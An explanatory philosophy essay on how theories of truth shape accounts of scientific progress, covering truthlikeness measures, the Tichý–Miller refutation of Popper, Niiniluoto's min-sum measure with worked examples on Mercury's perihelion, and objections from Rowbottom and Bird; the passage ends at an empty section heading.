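# Theories of truth and the measurement of scientific progress

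## What truth, progress and realism mean in this debate

Scientific progress is the improvement of science over time. Hardly anyone denies that science has improved, but philosophers disagree about what that improvement consists of, partly because they disagree about what truth is. Some hold that science progresses by getting closer to a truth independent of us. Others define truth as what inquiry would settle on, or as what works in practice. Still others measure progress by correct predictions or solved problems, without using truth.

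Until the middle of the twentieth century, the usual view was that science grows by adding newly established truths to an existing stock. Karl Popper, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend rejected this view. The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) that all three thought new theories often contradict and replace old ones, but that Popper and Kuhn disagreed about what this meant for progress. Popper thought that successive theories could approach the truth even if they were false, while Kuhn judged theories by their capacity to solve problems. Niiniluoto himself defends a descendant of Popper's position.

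### Progress as improvement towards a goal

"Progress" is an evaluative word, unlike "change" or "development". Calling the step from A to B progress means judging B to be better than A by some standard, and that standard comes from a goal. Niiniluoto's encyclopedia entry gives the example of two travellers, one who wants to get as far as possible from Helsinki and one who wants to reach San Francisco. The first measures progress by the distance from Helsinki and the second by the distance still to go, so they may disagree about the same day's journey. Kuhn wanted to measure scientific progress from its starting point, and recommended thinking of science as "evolution-from-what-we-know". Realists usually measure it by how close science has come to a truth that nobody yet possesses.

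The philosophical debate is about cognitive progress, not progress in funding, training or instruments. Larry Laudan defined cognitive progress broadly in 1977 as progress in the intellectual aspirations of science. Niiniluoto defines it more narrowly, as success in seeking knowledge or truth. In *Scientific Progress* (2023), Darrell Rowbottom objects that a definition of this kind builds its author's answer into the question. The objection is fair, because Niiniluoto's definition rules out in advance Kuhn's view that scientists aim to solve puzzles. Laudan's wording is therefore the safer place to start.

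An account of progress has to settle what we are comparing (theories, beliefs, methods, instruments) and which property makes one of these better than another. The two choices constrain each other. A laboratory method is neither true nor false, so if truth is the only property that counts, inventing a better method can promote progress but cannot itself be progress. Extra research funding clearly promotes cognitive progress without itself being cognitive progress. Rowbottom finds the scanning electron microscope harder to classify. One might argue that it was an advance in itself, because it enabled researchers to do new things, and also that it promoted progress by leading them to new truths.

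Progress itself is also different from the signs we use to recognise it. In the 1970s scientists published hundreds of papers on polywater, supposedly a polymer of ordinary water. They now think the samples were something else, and most blame contamination by sweat. The field would have seemed to be advancing quickly if measured by papers or citations. Such counts may show how much a publication influenced the scientific community, but that influence can be in the wrong direction.

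Niiniluoto distinguishes real progress, an actual gain, from estimated progress, a gain that the available evidence leads us to expect. Real progress can occur without anyone knowing it, and an estimate can be mistaken. Laudan ruled out truth as a goal because he required that a rational goal be reachable and that we be able to recognise when we have reached or approached it. Niiniluoto replies that this requirement is too strong, and that it is reasonable to pursue a distant goal as long as there are reasonable indicators of movement towards it. Nobody can make progress in walking to the moon, but a person can become morally better without any prospect of moral perfection. His reply leaves open whether we have any such indicators for truth.

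### Mercury's orbit under Newton and under Einstein

The orbit of Mercury is a convenient test case because physicists can quantify the improvement. Mercury moves round the Sun in an ellipse, and the point of the ellipse nearest the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly forward. In Newton's theory, a lone planet orbiting a perfectly spherical Sun would retrace the same ellipse for ever. The pull of the other planets turns Mercury's ellipse by about 532 arcseconds a century, an arcsecond being 1/3600 of a degree. Astronomers observe about 575, after allowing for the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. The difference of 43 arcseconds a century is so small that, at that rate alone, the ellipse would take some three million years to turn once.

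In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and put it at 38 arcseconds. Simon Newcomb, in the United States, raised the figure to 43 in 1882. Le Verrier had already attributed irregularities in Uranus's motion to an unseen planet, and other astronomers had then found Neptune close to where he calculated it would be. He proposed that an unseen planet was affecting Mercury too. Astronomers searched for this planet, which they called Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit but never found it.

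In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing advance from general relativity, the theory in which gravity is a curvature of spacetime and no longer a force between bodies. The extra advance in each orbit, in radians, is

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit, and e the eccentricity, a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury GM is 1.327 × 10²⁰ m³/s², a is 5.791 × 10¹⁰ m and e is 0.2056. The formula then gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, for each orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Einstein had no spare constant to adjust, since every quantity in the formula was known from elsewhere.

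The formula also connects the two theories, because c² is in the denominator. If the speed of light is allowed to grow without limit, the extra advance shrinks to zero, leaving Newton's result. Niiniluoto warns that such a link does not by itself make a change of theory progressive. Infinitely many mutually incompatible theories would reduce to classical mechanics in the same way, so picking out the best of them requires a further standard.

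The change from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's brought a better prediction and a different account of what gravity is. Philosophers of nearly every school count the change as progress, but they disagree about whether the better prediction was the progress itself or only a sign of it.

### What it is for a statement to be true

According to the correspondence theory of truth, a statement is true if and only if the world is as the statement describes it, whatever anyone believes or could find out. Around 1910, G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell arrived at a modern version, in which a belief is true when it corresponds to a fact. For example, the belief that a certain man sings is true if the world contains a fact whose constituents are the man and singing. Explaining this correspondence is difficult, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) lists the lack of a fully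 adequate explanation among the standing objections to the theory.

In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for the sentences of a formal language without mentioning facts. He used two relations between words and things. A name refers to a thing, and a thing satisfies a predicate when the predicate applies to it. Take the sentence "Snow is white", and treat "snow" for simplicity as a name. The definition needs these clauses:

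- "Snow" refers to snow.
- A thing satisfies "is white" if and only if it is white.
- A sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if the thing to which the name refers satisfies the predicate.

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow satisfies "is white", and snow satisfies "is white" if and only if snow is white. Similar rules cover "not" and "or". For example, a sentence that joins two others with "or" is true if and only if at least one of them is true. Together, a handful of rules give truth conditions for infinitely many sentences. Tarski required an adequate definition of truth to imply, for every sentence of the language, a statement of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white".

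Most philosophers read Tarski's theory as a version of the correspondence theory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*. This reading needs a separate account of reference. Hartry Field observed in 1972 that Tarski's clauses do not explain what makes the word "snow" refer to snow. If the explanation is some causal connection between the word and snow, then truth does rest on a relation between language and the world. But a philosopher who ties truth to what we can verify may also accept clauses like Tarski's and explain reference differently, so Tarski's definition does not decide between the correspondence theory and its rivals. Hilary Putnam's verdict was harsher. He wrote that as a philosophical account of truth the theory "fails as badly as it is possible for an account to fail". The need for an account of reference matters for science because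 a realist has to explain how words such as "electron" or "spacetime" refer to things that nobody observes directly.

Pragmatist theories of truth explain truth by its role in inquiry and action. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, identified the truth with the opinion that investigators would reach if they pushed inquiry far enough. William James linked truth to what is useful to believe in the long run, and John Dewey came to prefer the term "warranted assertibility", the standing that a claim gains through controlled inquiry. The contemporary philosopher Hasok Chang holds that a statement is true to the extent that people can rely on it in operationally coherent activities, which are activities whose parts fit together to achieve their aim. An objection to one of these proposals may not apply to the others. The early pragmatists wanted to know what agreement with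 reality means in practice, rather than simply rejecting the idea that truth is correspondence.

Deflationism is the view that to call a statement true is only to assert it, so truth has no nature for a theory to describe. Many deflationists start from Frank Ramsey's 1927 idea that "It is true that snow is white" means the same as "Snow is white". They grant that the word "true" is useful for generalising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of papal infallibility. Without the word "true", a believer would have to assert, one by one, everything that any pope will ever say. A deflationist can therefore agree that astronomers hold more truths about Mercury than they did in 1850, but would mean this as a short way of endorsing what astronomers have come to believe since, without attributing any further property to those beliefs.

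### Kirkham's three projects

Some of these theories may be answers to different questions. Richard Kirkham, in a 1992 book on which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) draws, separated three projects:

- The metaphysical project is to find what makes a statement true, in the form of necessary and sufficient conditions.
- The justification project is to find some characteristic of most true statements by which we can judge whether a given statement is probably true.
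- The speech-act project is to explain what people are doing when they call a statement true.

Suppose an astronomer states that Mercury's perihelion advances by 575 arcseconds a century. On the correspondence theory, the planet's motion makes the statement true. We can tell that it is true from long records of the planet's position. A colleague who answers "That's true" endorses the statement and perhaps takes on a duty to defend it.

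Usefulness and survival under testing are plausible criteria for judging whether a claim is true. They do much worse as strict definitions of truth, because there are useful falsehoods and useless truths. The encyclopedia's entry on pragmatic theories therefore assigns pragmatists to the justification and speech-act projects, where it considers their position sound. Pragmatists need not accept this assignment. Susan Haack argued in 1976 that their view of meaning leaves no room for a sharp division between defining truth and giving a criterion for it. Critics of pragmatism have argued since 1908 that nobody can choose a criterion of truth without first knowing what truth is. Anyone who gives up the distinction between truth and its criteria will find it hard to distinguish real progress from estimated progress, at least where progress means a gain in truth.

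### Scientific realism and its opponents

Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are at least approximately true of a mind-independent world, including its unobservable parts. It combines claims about the world, about what theories mean, and about what we may believe. For general relativity, the claim about the world is that spacetime has its structure regardless of what physicists think. The claim about meaning is that we should read "mass curves spacetime" literally, as a description that is either true or false. The claim about belief is that the theory's success, in explaining Mercury's orbit and much else, gives us good reason to think it approximately true. Realists commonly support this last claim with the no-miracles argument, that the approximate truth of theories best explains why science succeeds.

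Realism in this sense does not require certainty. Niiniluoto notes that most scientists are fallibilists, who regard every theory as open to correction. A fallibilist realist needs the idea of truthlikeness to count a move from one false theory to another as progress. Truthlikeness is the closeness of a theory, which may be false, to the whole truth about a question.

Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for predicting and controlling observable events and that we should judge them as tools. The strict instrumentalist rejects the realist's claim about meaning. On this view, Einstein's equations are better than Newton's for computing Mercury's position, and there is no further question of whether spacetime is really curved. Instrumentalists often look back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who in 1906 compared scientific progress to a rising tide, in which single waves run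 up and fall back while the water slowly climbs. But Duhem was not purely an instrumentalist, since he also thought that theories approach a "natural classification" of experimental laws, which adds a realist element to his account of progress.

Bas van Fraassen, who set out constructive empiricism in 1980, agrees with realists that theories should be taken literally, as true or false descriptions, but disagrees with them about the aim of science. He holds that science aims only at empirical adequacy, meaning the truth of what a theory implies about observable things, and that to accept a theory is to believe no more than that.

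### How the two choices combine

A philosopher's theory of truth and measure of progress are thus separate choices. The table places six philosophers by both.

| Philosopher | Truth | Measure of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Niiniluoto | Correspondence, in Tarski's form | Increase in truthlikeness |
| Van Fraassen | Theories are literally true or false of the world, as on the correspondence theory | None worked out; increase in empirical adequacy would fit his view |
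| Peirce | Pragmatist: what inquiry would settle on | Movement of opinion towards that settlement |
| Chang | Pragmatist: what people can rely on in operationally coherent activity | Growth in the stock of coherent practices, old ones included |
| Laudan | No new definition; truth is unfit to be a goal because we cannot recognise it | Problems solved, less the anomalies and conceptual problems that a theory generates |
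| Kuhn | Avoids the notion in his account of progress | Accuracy of prediction and capacity to solve puzzles |

The choices are linked because a pragmatist definition of truth also supplies a measure of progress. If a statement is true to the extent that people can rely on it in coherent activity, then an increase in what people can reliably do is an increase in truth. The correspondence theory supplies no such measure, because a theory could predict every observable event correctly and be false about everything else. Correspondence theorists therefore still have to decide whether progress lies in truer theories, as Niiniluoto holds, or in better predictions, as van Fraassen does. Chang and Laudan both measure progress by what scientists manage to do with their theories, but only Chang counts such a gain as a gain in truth.

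In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 academic philosophers completed, 51.4% accepted or leaned towards a correspondence theory of truth, 24.5% a deflationary theory and 10.2% an epistemic theory (the option nearest to pragmatism). On science, 72.4% accepted or leaned towards realism and 15.0% towards anti-realism. There were 1,222 scientific realists and 844 correspondence theorists, so at least 378 of the realists did not endorse the theory of truth most often associated with realism. Only 23% of the philosophers invited took part, so the percentages are a rough guide to the profession.

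## Progress as getting closer to a truth independent of us

Popper's view that successive theories can approach the truth even if they are all false makes sense only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Otherwise, if Newton's and Einstein's theories are both false, the change from one to the other left physics as far from its goal as before. Graham Oddie and Gustavo Cevolani, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), call defining this closeness the logical problem of truthlikeness. They think philosophers took it up only in the 1960s because until then most hoped for infallible knowledge and so had little reason to compare falsehoods.

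Ordinary judgements suggest that one false claim can be closer to the truth than another. The solar system has eight planets, so it is false that it has nine and false that it has nine billion, but the second error is far worse. In a 1972 passage quoted in Johansson's *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016), Popper remarks that some people, including Einstein, suspect that Einstein's theory of gravity is untrue but a better approximation to the truth than Newton's. Popper wanted to be able to say this "with a good conscience". He did not promise a test for which of two theories is closer to the truth, just as a definition of truth does not provide a test for truth.

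### Why probability and information are not enough

Suppose astronomers ask how many planets there are and consider only the whole numbers from 0 to 10. The truth is 8. An answer may give a single number or leave several open, as "7 or 8" does. "I don't know" leaves all eleven open.

Probability is a poor measure of closeness to the truth. A probable answer is one that we have reason to think true, but it may be probable only because it is vague. The most probable answer here is "I don't know", which amounts to saying that the number lies somewhere from 0 to 10, and that is certain whatever the evidence. Niiniluoto points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, on this measure, scientists who were unsure of an answer could always make progress by retreating to a vaguer one. The whole truth, "8", would score lowest of all the true answers because it is the most specific and therefore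 the least probable.

Popper had concluded by 1934 that science should look for bold theories, which are improbable because they rule out a great deal. Yet the amount a theory rules out cannot be the measure of progress either. The philosopher Isaac Levi measured the information in an answer by the number of complete answers it excludes. With eleven complete answers to choose from, "2", "7" and "8" each exclude ten, so an astronomer who gave up "2" for "8" would have gained nothing by this measure. Another common measure of information is one minus the probability. By that measure, a contradiction would be the most informative theory, because its probability is zero, and adding more falsehoods to a false theory could improve it.

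In 1967 Levi combined the two considerations. He scored an answer as

a × information + (1 − a) × truth value

where the truth value is 1 or 0, information runs from 0 to 1, and the weight a, which is below ½, expresses how much error an inquirer will risk for the sake of an informative answer. With a = 0.4, "8" scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0.6, and "7" and "2" both score 0.4. This gives the whole truth its proper place, but it ranks every false answer below complete ignorance and treats near misses and wild ones alike. Levi wanted a rule for deciding which hypotheses to accept, and for that purpose such scores may be reasonable. A measure of progress through false theories also has to register how far off an answer is.

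### Popper's definition and its refutation

Popper published his own definition in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He treated a theory as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from it. Even a false theory has true consequences. For example, if there are nine planets, then there are more than five. Popper's definition makes theory A closer to the truth than theory B if and only if:

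- every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A;
- every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B; and
- A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

The definition works well for comparing true theories. They have no false consequences, so the one that implies more is closer to the truth, and the complete truth ranks highest. The definition also suited Popper's view that scientists should try to refute their theories. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)*, it let scientists use refuted theories as evidence. If every experiment that refuted theory A also refuted theory B, and A made some correct predictions that B did not, scientists could take this as a sign that A was closer to the truth.

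In 1974 the logicians Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under Popper's definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) sets out the proof. Suppose that A and B are both false and A is closer to the truth by the definition. Since A is false, it has at least one false consequence, f. The third condition leaves two possibilities.

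1. A has a true consequence, p, that B lacks. Then A also implies "p and f", which is false because f is false. B does not imply "p and f", since it would then imply p. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, which breaks the second condition.
2. B has a false consequence, g, that A lacks. Consider the sentence "if f then g", which in standard logic is true whenever f is false. B implies this sentence because B implies g. A does not imply it, because A implies f, and from f and "if f then g" it would follow that g. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, which breaks the first condition.

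The supposition fails either way. For example, let A be "There are 9 planets" and B "There are 20 planets". A correctly implies that there are fewer than 15, which B does not, but A also implies the falsehood "There are 9 planets and fewer than 15", which B does not imply either. B wrongly implies that there are more than 15, so it also implies "If there are 9 planets, there are more than 15", which is true only because there are not 9. Each theory therefore has a true consequence and a false one that the other lacks, so neither counts as closer to the truth under the definition.

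Popper later wrote that he had accepted the criticism within minutes of hearing it. He was tempted to compare only the theories' true consequences instead, but by that measure the logically stronger of two false theories always counts as closer to the truth. For example, "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "There are nine planets". Anyone who knew a theory to be false could improve it by adding any claim at all, so critics call this the "child's play" objection.

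Some philosophers, including Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner, keep Popper's approach but count only the consequences they regard as relevant. This allows many comparisons between false theories, but in its basic form it still ranks no falsehood above even an empty truth such as "Either there are nine planets or there are not". Schurz and Weingartner answer this by giving each relevant consequence a weight and adding up the weights, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this method assumes a finite number of consequences.

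### Niiniluoto's min-sum measure

Tichý and the Finnish philosopher Risto Hilpinen instead treated truthlikeness as a kind of likeness, so that a false description is close to the truth if the situation it describes resembles the actual one. In Tichý's example, the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The description "cold, rainy and windy" gets one feature wrong, while "cold, dry and still" gets all three wrong and so is further from the truth. Popper's method could not separate the two descriptions because they have the same number of true consequences and the same number of false ones.

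Hilpinen compared answers by the nearest and the furthest situations that they allow. His method could rank false theories, but none of them came out closer to the truth than any truth. Newton's theory was therefore no better than saying nothing. Niiniluoto's measure, which he developed fully in 1987, removes this restriction. It starts from a question, a list of complete answers of which exactly one is true, and a distance between any two of them. The distance is 0 between an answer and itself and never more than 1. Niiniluoto then calculates two quantities for any answer g:

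- Dmin is the distance from the truth to the nearest complete answer that g leaves open. It is 0 whenever g is true.
- Dsum is the sum of the distances from the truth of all the complete answers that g leaves open, divided by the same sum for the whole list. It runs from 0 for the exact truth to 1 for "I don't know".

The degree of truthlikeness is

Tr(g) = 1 − (a × Dmin + b × Dsum)

where a is the weight given to coming close to the truth and b the weight given to excluding answers that are far from it. Both weights are positive and together they do not exceed 1. Niiniluoto finds that making a twice b gives reasonable results in many applications.

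In the planets example, let the distance between two numbers be their difference divided by 10, and let a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. The distances of all eleven numbers from 8 add up to 3.9. For the answer "7", Dmin is 0.1 and Dsum is 0.1/3.9, or about 0.026, so Tr is 1 − (0.06 + 0.008), or about 0.93. "I don't know" allows all eleven numbers, including 8, so its Dmin is 0 and its Dsum is 1, which gives a Tr of 0.70. For "2", Dmin is 0.6 and Dsum is 0.6/3.9, which gives a Tr of about 0.59. The table includes other answers.

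| Answer | True or false | Dmin | Dsum | Tr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | True | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "7, 8 or 9" | True | 0 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| "2 or 8" | True | 0 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| "7" | False | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| "3 or more" | True | 0 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "4" | False | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| "I don't know" | True | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| "Any number but 8" | False | 0.1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| "2" | False | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

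A false answer can thus score higher than no answer, as "7" and "4" do, or lower, as "2" does. "7" even scores higher than "3 or more", which is true but vague. Niiniluoto calls an answer misleading if it scores lower than no answer. "Any number but 8" comes as close to being true as "7" does, but it is misleading because it excludes only the truth.

If the weights a and b are swapped, ignorance scores only 0.40, less than even the worst single number, "0", which scores 0.64. Whether a false answer is better than none therefore depends on how much an inquirer cares about getting a definite answer. The order among single numbers does not depend on the weights, because a number nearer the truth has both a smaller Dmin and a smaller Dsum. This second comparison matters more for Popper's purpose, since he wanted to rank one definite false theory above another.

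### Real progress as a rise in truthlikeness

Niiniluoto counts a step from one answer to another as real progress if and only if the second has a higher Tr. The definition does not mention evidence or belief. Astronomers who replaced "2" with "7" because of misleading data would therefore have made real progress, and they would have gone backwards if good data had happened to lead them from "7" to "2". Scientists do not have the true answer to compare with, so they have to estimate Tr.

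Kuhn doubted whether it helps to imagine "some one full, objective, true account of nature" and to measure progress by how far science still is from it. Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, replies that his definition does not require such an account. To be compared, two theories need only be rival answers to the same question, in a vocabulary rich enough to state both. He compares this to counting towards infinity. Every whole number is infinitely far from infinity, but 7 is further along than 5, because it is closer than 5 to any number from 7 upwards. On this view, people choose the question and the vocabulary, and the world determines which answer is true. This makes truth independent of us in the sense that the correspondence theory requires, although critics object that a theory's measured closeness to the truth can change with the vocabulary.

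The traditional picture of science as a growing stock of truths covers only some of the changes that count as progress by this definition. Moving from ignorance to the truth is progress, and so is moving from a true answer to a more specific true answer. But it is also progress to move from ignorance to a false answer that is close enough to the truth, or from one falsehood to a closer one. Weakening a false theory until it allows for the truth can also be progress. For example, changing "2" to "2 or 8" raises the score from 0.59 to 0.95. Scientists could weaken any theory by adding "or" and some vague truth, but this easy change is not always progress. Adding "or 3 or more" to "7" turns it into "3 or more", which lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.86.

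Adding a truth to a false theory with "and" can also lower its score. Niiniluoto's encyclopedia entry gives the example of a theory that there are 9 or 20 planets, which is false, though 9 is close to the true number, 8. Suppose astronomers who hold this theory learn, correctly, that the number is 8 or 20. If they simply add this to what they already believe, they must conclude that there are 20 planets. On a scale from 0 to 20, with distances divided by 20 and the same weights as before, their score falls from 0.94 to 0.61, which is worse than ignorance. Adding a truth to a true theory cannot lower its score, so accumulating truths is a safe route to progress only for scientists whose theory is already true.

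Many actual improvements in science have been steps from one false law to a closer one. The ideal gas law, pV = RT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules had no size and did not attract one another. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected it to

(p + α/V²)(V − β) = RT

where α allows for the attraction and β for the size of the molecules. Later physicists corrected this equation in turn. Niiniluoto treats the first law as a claim about real gases, and not about an imaginary ideal gas, so that both equations are answers to the same question and one can be closer to the truth than the other.

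### Scoring Newton and Einstein on Mercury

The advance of Mercury's perihelion is a number, so the min-sum measure applies to it directly. Suppose the question is how many arcseconds the perihelion advances in a century, the possible answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, and the truth is the observed figure of 575. Newton's theory, including the pull of the other planets, gives 532. That is off by 43 on a scale of 1,000, so it scores 0.974 with weights a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. Einstein's theory gives 575 and scores 1. "I don't know" scores 0.70, as it does for every question with these weights.

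These scores make Newton's failure look slight, partly because of how the question is framed. If we ask only how much of the advance remains after subtracting the effect of the other planets' pull, the truth is 43 and Newton's answer is 0. Newton's answer then scores 0.74 if the possible answers run from 0 to 100, but 0.47 if they run from 0 to 50, which counts as misleading. Einstein's scores 1 on both scales. Einstein's answer is therefore closer however the question is framed, but the size of the improvement depends on the framing, as does whether Newton's answer was better than nothing. A realist who needs only the ranking can accept this, but one who wants to say how close a theory is to the truth also has to defend a choice of question and scale.

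But all these scores are for a prediction, so van Fraassen could accept every one of them as a gain in empirical adequacy. Niiniluoto makes the stronger claim that Einstein's theory as a whole is closer to the truth, including what it implies about gravity itself. To score that claim, he would need a list of rival complete accounts of gravity and a measure of the distance between them. Predictions about Mercury can be compared in arcseconds, but no such unit measures how far a force acting between bodies is from a curvature of spacetime. His definition explains what it would mean for Einstein's account to be closer to the truth once such a measure is given, but the Mercury figures alone do not provide one.

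### Rival measures

Min-sum is the best-known measure of closeness to the actual truth, but Tichý and Oddie prefer to average the distances from the truth of all the possibilities an answer leaves open. For the planets, this gives "7" a score of 0.90, "I don't know" 0.65 and "2" 0.40, which is the same order as before. The two measures rank some true answers differently. "0 or 8" is true and excludes nine of the eleven numbers, yet it scores only 0.60 by averaging, less than "I don't know". By min-sum it scores 0.94. Niiniluoto rejects averaging because he thinks that moving from a truth to a stronger one must always be progress.

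Oddie and Cevolani question that principle. The false answers "10 to 20 planets", "11 to 20 planets" and so on, up to "20 planets", grow more specific and, intuitively, further from the truth. Adding "or 8" to each makes them all true. It would be strange if this small addition turned a steady decline into a steady improvement, as Niiniluoto's principle requires. The disagreement may reflect different interests. The average is the expected error of a number picked at random from those left open, so it suits someone who has to act on the answer as it stands. Someone who means to keep inquiring is better off with "8 or 20", because it leaves only one wrong number to eliminate.

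Oddie and Cevolani also find a flaw in min-sum. When it is hot, rainy and windy, their version of the measure ranks "cold, dry and still" closer to the truth than "cold and dry", although the first description contains an extra mistake. But their version gives the plain sum of distances the same weight as the minimum. If we divide the sum by its total for all eight kinds of weather, as Niiniluoto does, and use weights of 0.6 for the minimum and 0.3 for the sum, "cold and dry" scores 0.48 for closeness to the truth and "cold, dry and still" only 0.33. The objection therefore applies to a particular choice of weights and scale, not to every measure of this type.

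In *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures*, the Dutch philosopher of science Theo Kuipers is mainly interested in the truth about what is possible, for example physically possible, and treats the truth about what is actual as a special case. This suits laws of nature, which limit what can happen. One of his examples is an electric circuit with four switches and a bulb. There are 32 conceivable combinations of switches on or off and bulb lit or dark, but the wiring allows only 16 of them, because each setting of the switches fixes whether the bulb is lit.

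For Kuipers, a theory that excludes some combinations is true if it excludes only impossible ones. He scores a true theory by dividing the number of combinations that are really possible by the number the theory allows. In his circuit, 16 of the 32 combinations are possible, so a theory that excludes nothing scores 16/32, or 0.5. The law that the bulb cannot light unless the fourth switch is on excludes 8 combinations and leaves 24, so it scores 16/24, or about 0.67. A full description of the wiring scores 1. For theories that wrongly exclude any possible combination, he multiplies this comparison of sizes by a measure of similarity. Like Niiniluoto, he ranks the stronger of two true laws of this kind above the weaker.

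### Rowbottom's objection: progress after the true theory

Whichever measure of truthlikeness we choose, a theory that reaches the top score cannot be improved on that measure. Rowbottom, in *Scientific Progress Without Increasing Verisimilitude*, thinks science could still progress from there. He asks us to imagine that all the leading physicists in some area, such as mechanics, have found its true general theory and justifiably believe that they have. If progress were only increasing truthlikeness, they could make no further progress in that area. But the theory might be too complicated to yield predictions, or might depend on quantities that nobody can measure. It might also leave the physicists with little sense of how changes in one thing affect another.

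Rowbottom gives the example of a pendulum. The complete theory covers friction at the bearing, air resistance and the mass of the rod, and it contains the sine of the angle of swing. A physicist could know all this without noticing that the sine of a small angle nearly equals the angle in radians. At 10 degrees, the angle is 0.1745 radians and its sine is 0.1736, a difference of half a per cent. For small swings, the force pulling the pendulum back is therefore almost proportional to its displacement, so with little friction it moves in almost simple harmonic motion, the regular oscillation of a weight on a spring. A physicist who knows the true theory still has to derive this result from it.

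Niiniluoto answers that his definition is idealised, because it treats anyone who knows a theory as knowing everything that follows from it. Real physicists don't know all of those consequences. For them, how a pendulum moves when it swings only slightly is an open question, and answering it takes them from ignorance to truth, which already counts as progress. They could also enrich their vocabulary and look for a deeper truth about the same subject. This reply deals with the pendulum, and it would also cover Lagrangian mechanics, which Rowbottom mentions as a theoretical advance that left Newton's laws of motion unquestioned. But progress now consists of gains on a great many separate questions, and Tr gives no way to tell which of them are worth asking.

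The reply is less effective where the useful model is false. Sailors navigating by night can treat the Earth as standing still at the centre of a rotating sphere of stars, and Rowbottom knows of no truer model that is as simple to use. Someone who already knew the true astronomy and then devised this model would gain a useful tool but no truer account of the heavens. Niiniluoto can allow for the model's value, because he accepts simplicity and manageability as secondary aims of applied science. Rowbottom disputes that they are secondary. He imagines chemists who can either find the true unified theory of their field or maximise their understanding and predictive power, but not both, and he sees nothing unscientific in choosing the second. Niiniluoto holds that a theory has to be true to explain adequately, which would make the choice impossible as described. Rowbottom thinks that false theories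 can give understanding. Even if they cannot, he argues, great predictive power may be worth as much as a true theory, because it lets us derive many truths about what we can observe.

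## Whether progress needs knowledge or understanding as well as truth

Astronomers who reach a better answer because of misleading data have made real progress by Niiniluoto's definition. The philosopher Alexander Bird rejects this in *What is Scientific Progress?* (2007). He argues that a community that reaches the truth by luck or by a bad method has made no progress, and that scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge.

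### Bird's argument from lucky truth

Bird first imagines a community that forms its beliefs by a weak or irrational method, such as astrology, and happens to hit on some truths. His second example is based on the French physicist René Blondlot, who announced in 1903 that he had found a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Many people in France believed him, but N-rays do not exist, and Bird considers Blondlot's reasons "entirely spurious and irrational". Bird then supposes that something in nature happened to fit Blondlot's description, so that his belief was true. If gaining true beliefs were enough for progress, French physics would have progressed in that case, a conclusion Bird calls "clearly wrong". In his view, Blondlot would still have lacked knowledge.

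Nearly all philosophers agree that knowledge requires a true belief held on good enough grounds. Most think it requires more than that. Someone who reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true and reasonable belief but does not know the time. Bird follows Timothy Williamson in treating knowledge as basic and not as a compound of belief, truth and justification. On Bird's account, even a justified true belief can fail to count as progress.

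A community that relied only on astrology would hardly count as scientific, so the debate has centred on N-rays. Rowbottom points out that Blondlot's belief rested on several other false beliefs. Even if N-rays had existed, these errors might have outweighed the one truth, and a philosopher who measures progress by truth could call the episode a step backwards. Bird replied in 2008 that people reject the example as progress before they think of any such errors, and that on the view he was attacking, only the true beliefs that scientists gain count towards progress. Cevolani and Luca Tambolo answered in 2013 that this is true only of a crude version of the view, because measures of truthlikeness take account of errors as well as truths.

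Bird could change the example so that Blondlot made fewer mistakes, but Rowbottom has another reply that does not depend on such details. He imagines a physicist whose belief in N-rays is true but unjustified, and who has no opinion about the evidence. A second physicist has a justified true belief in N-rays, but bases it on many justified false beliefs about the evidence. Rowbottom thinks the first is better off. He concludes that justification is a means to progress and not part of it, and in *What scientific progress is not* (2010) he argues that unjustified changes of belief can be progressive. Bird answers that he never treated justification as a good in its own right, because on his account nothing short of knowledge is progress. Most philosophers would say the second physicist lacks knowledge too, since the belief rests on falsehoods.

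Cevolani and Tambolo treat the imagined Blondlot as a case of real progress without estimated progress. Scientists need justification to claim progress, but not to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Aristarchus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets in the third century BC, and Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that continents drift. Both theories may have been close to the truth while the evidence of the time made them look unlikely. On Bird's account, progress came only with the later evidence, whereas on the truthlikeness account that evidence showed that progress had already occurred. An awkward consequence of the truthlikeness account is that a community that sensibly gave up a lucky true belief for lack of evidence would have gone backwards.

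Bird's examples show that we are reluctant to credit lucky guessers. But Finnur Dellsén (2018), in *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts*, mentions another explanation, that we hesitate to call the result progress because we disapprove of how the scientists reached it.

### Knowing that a false theory is approximately true

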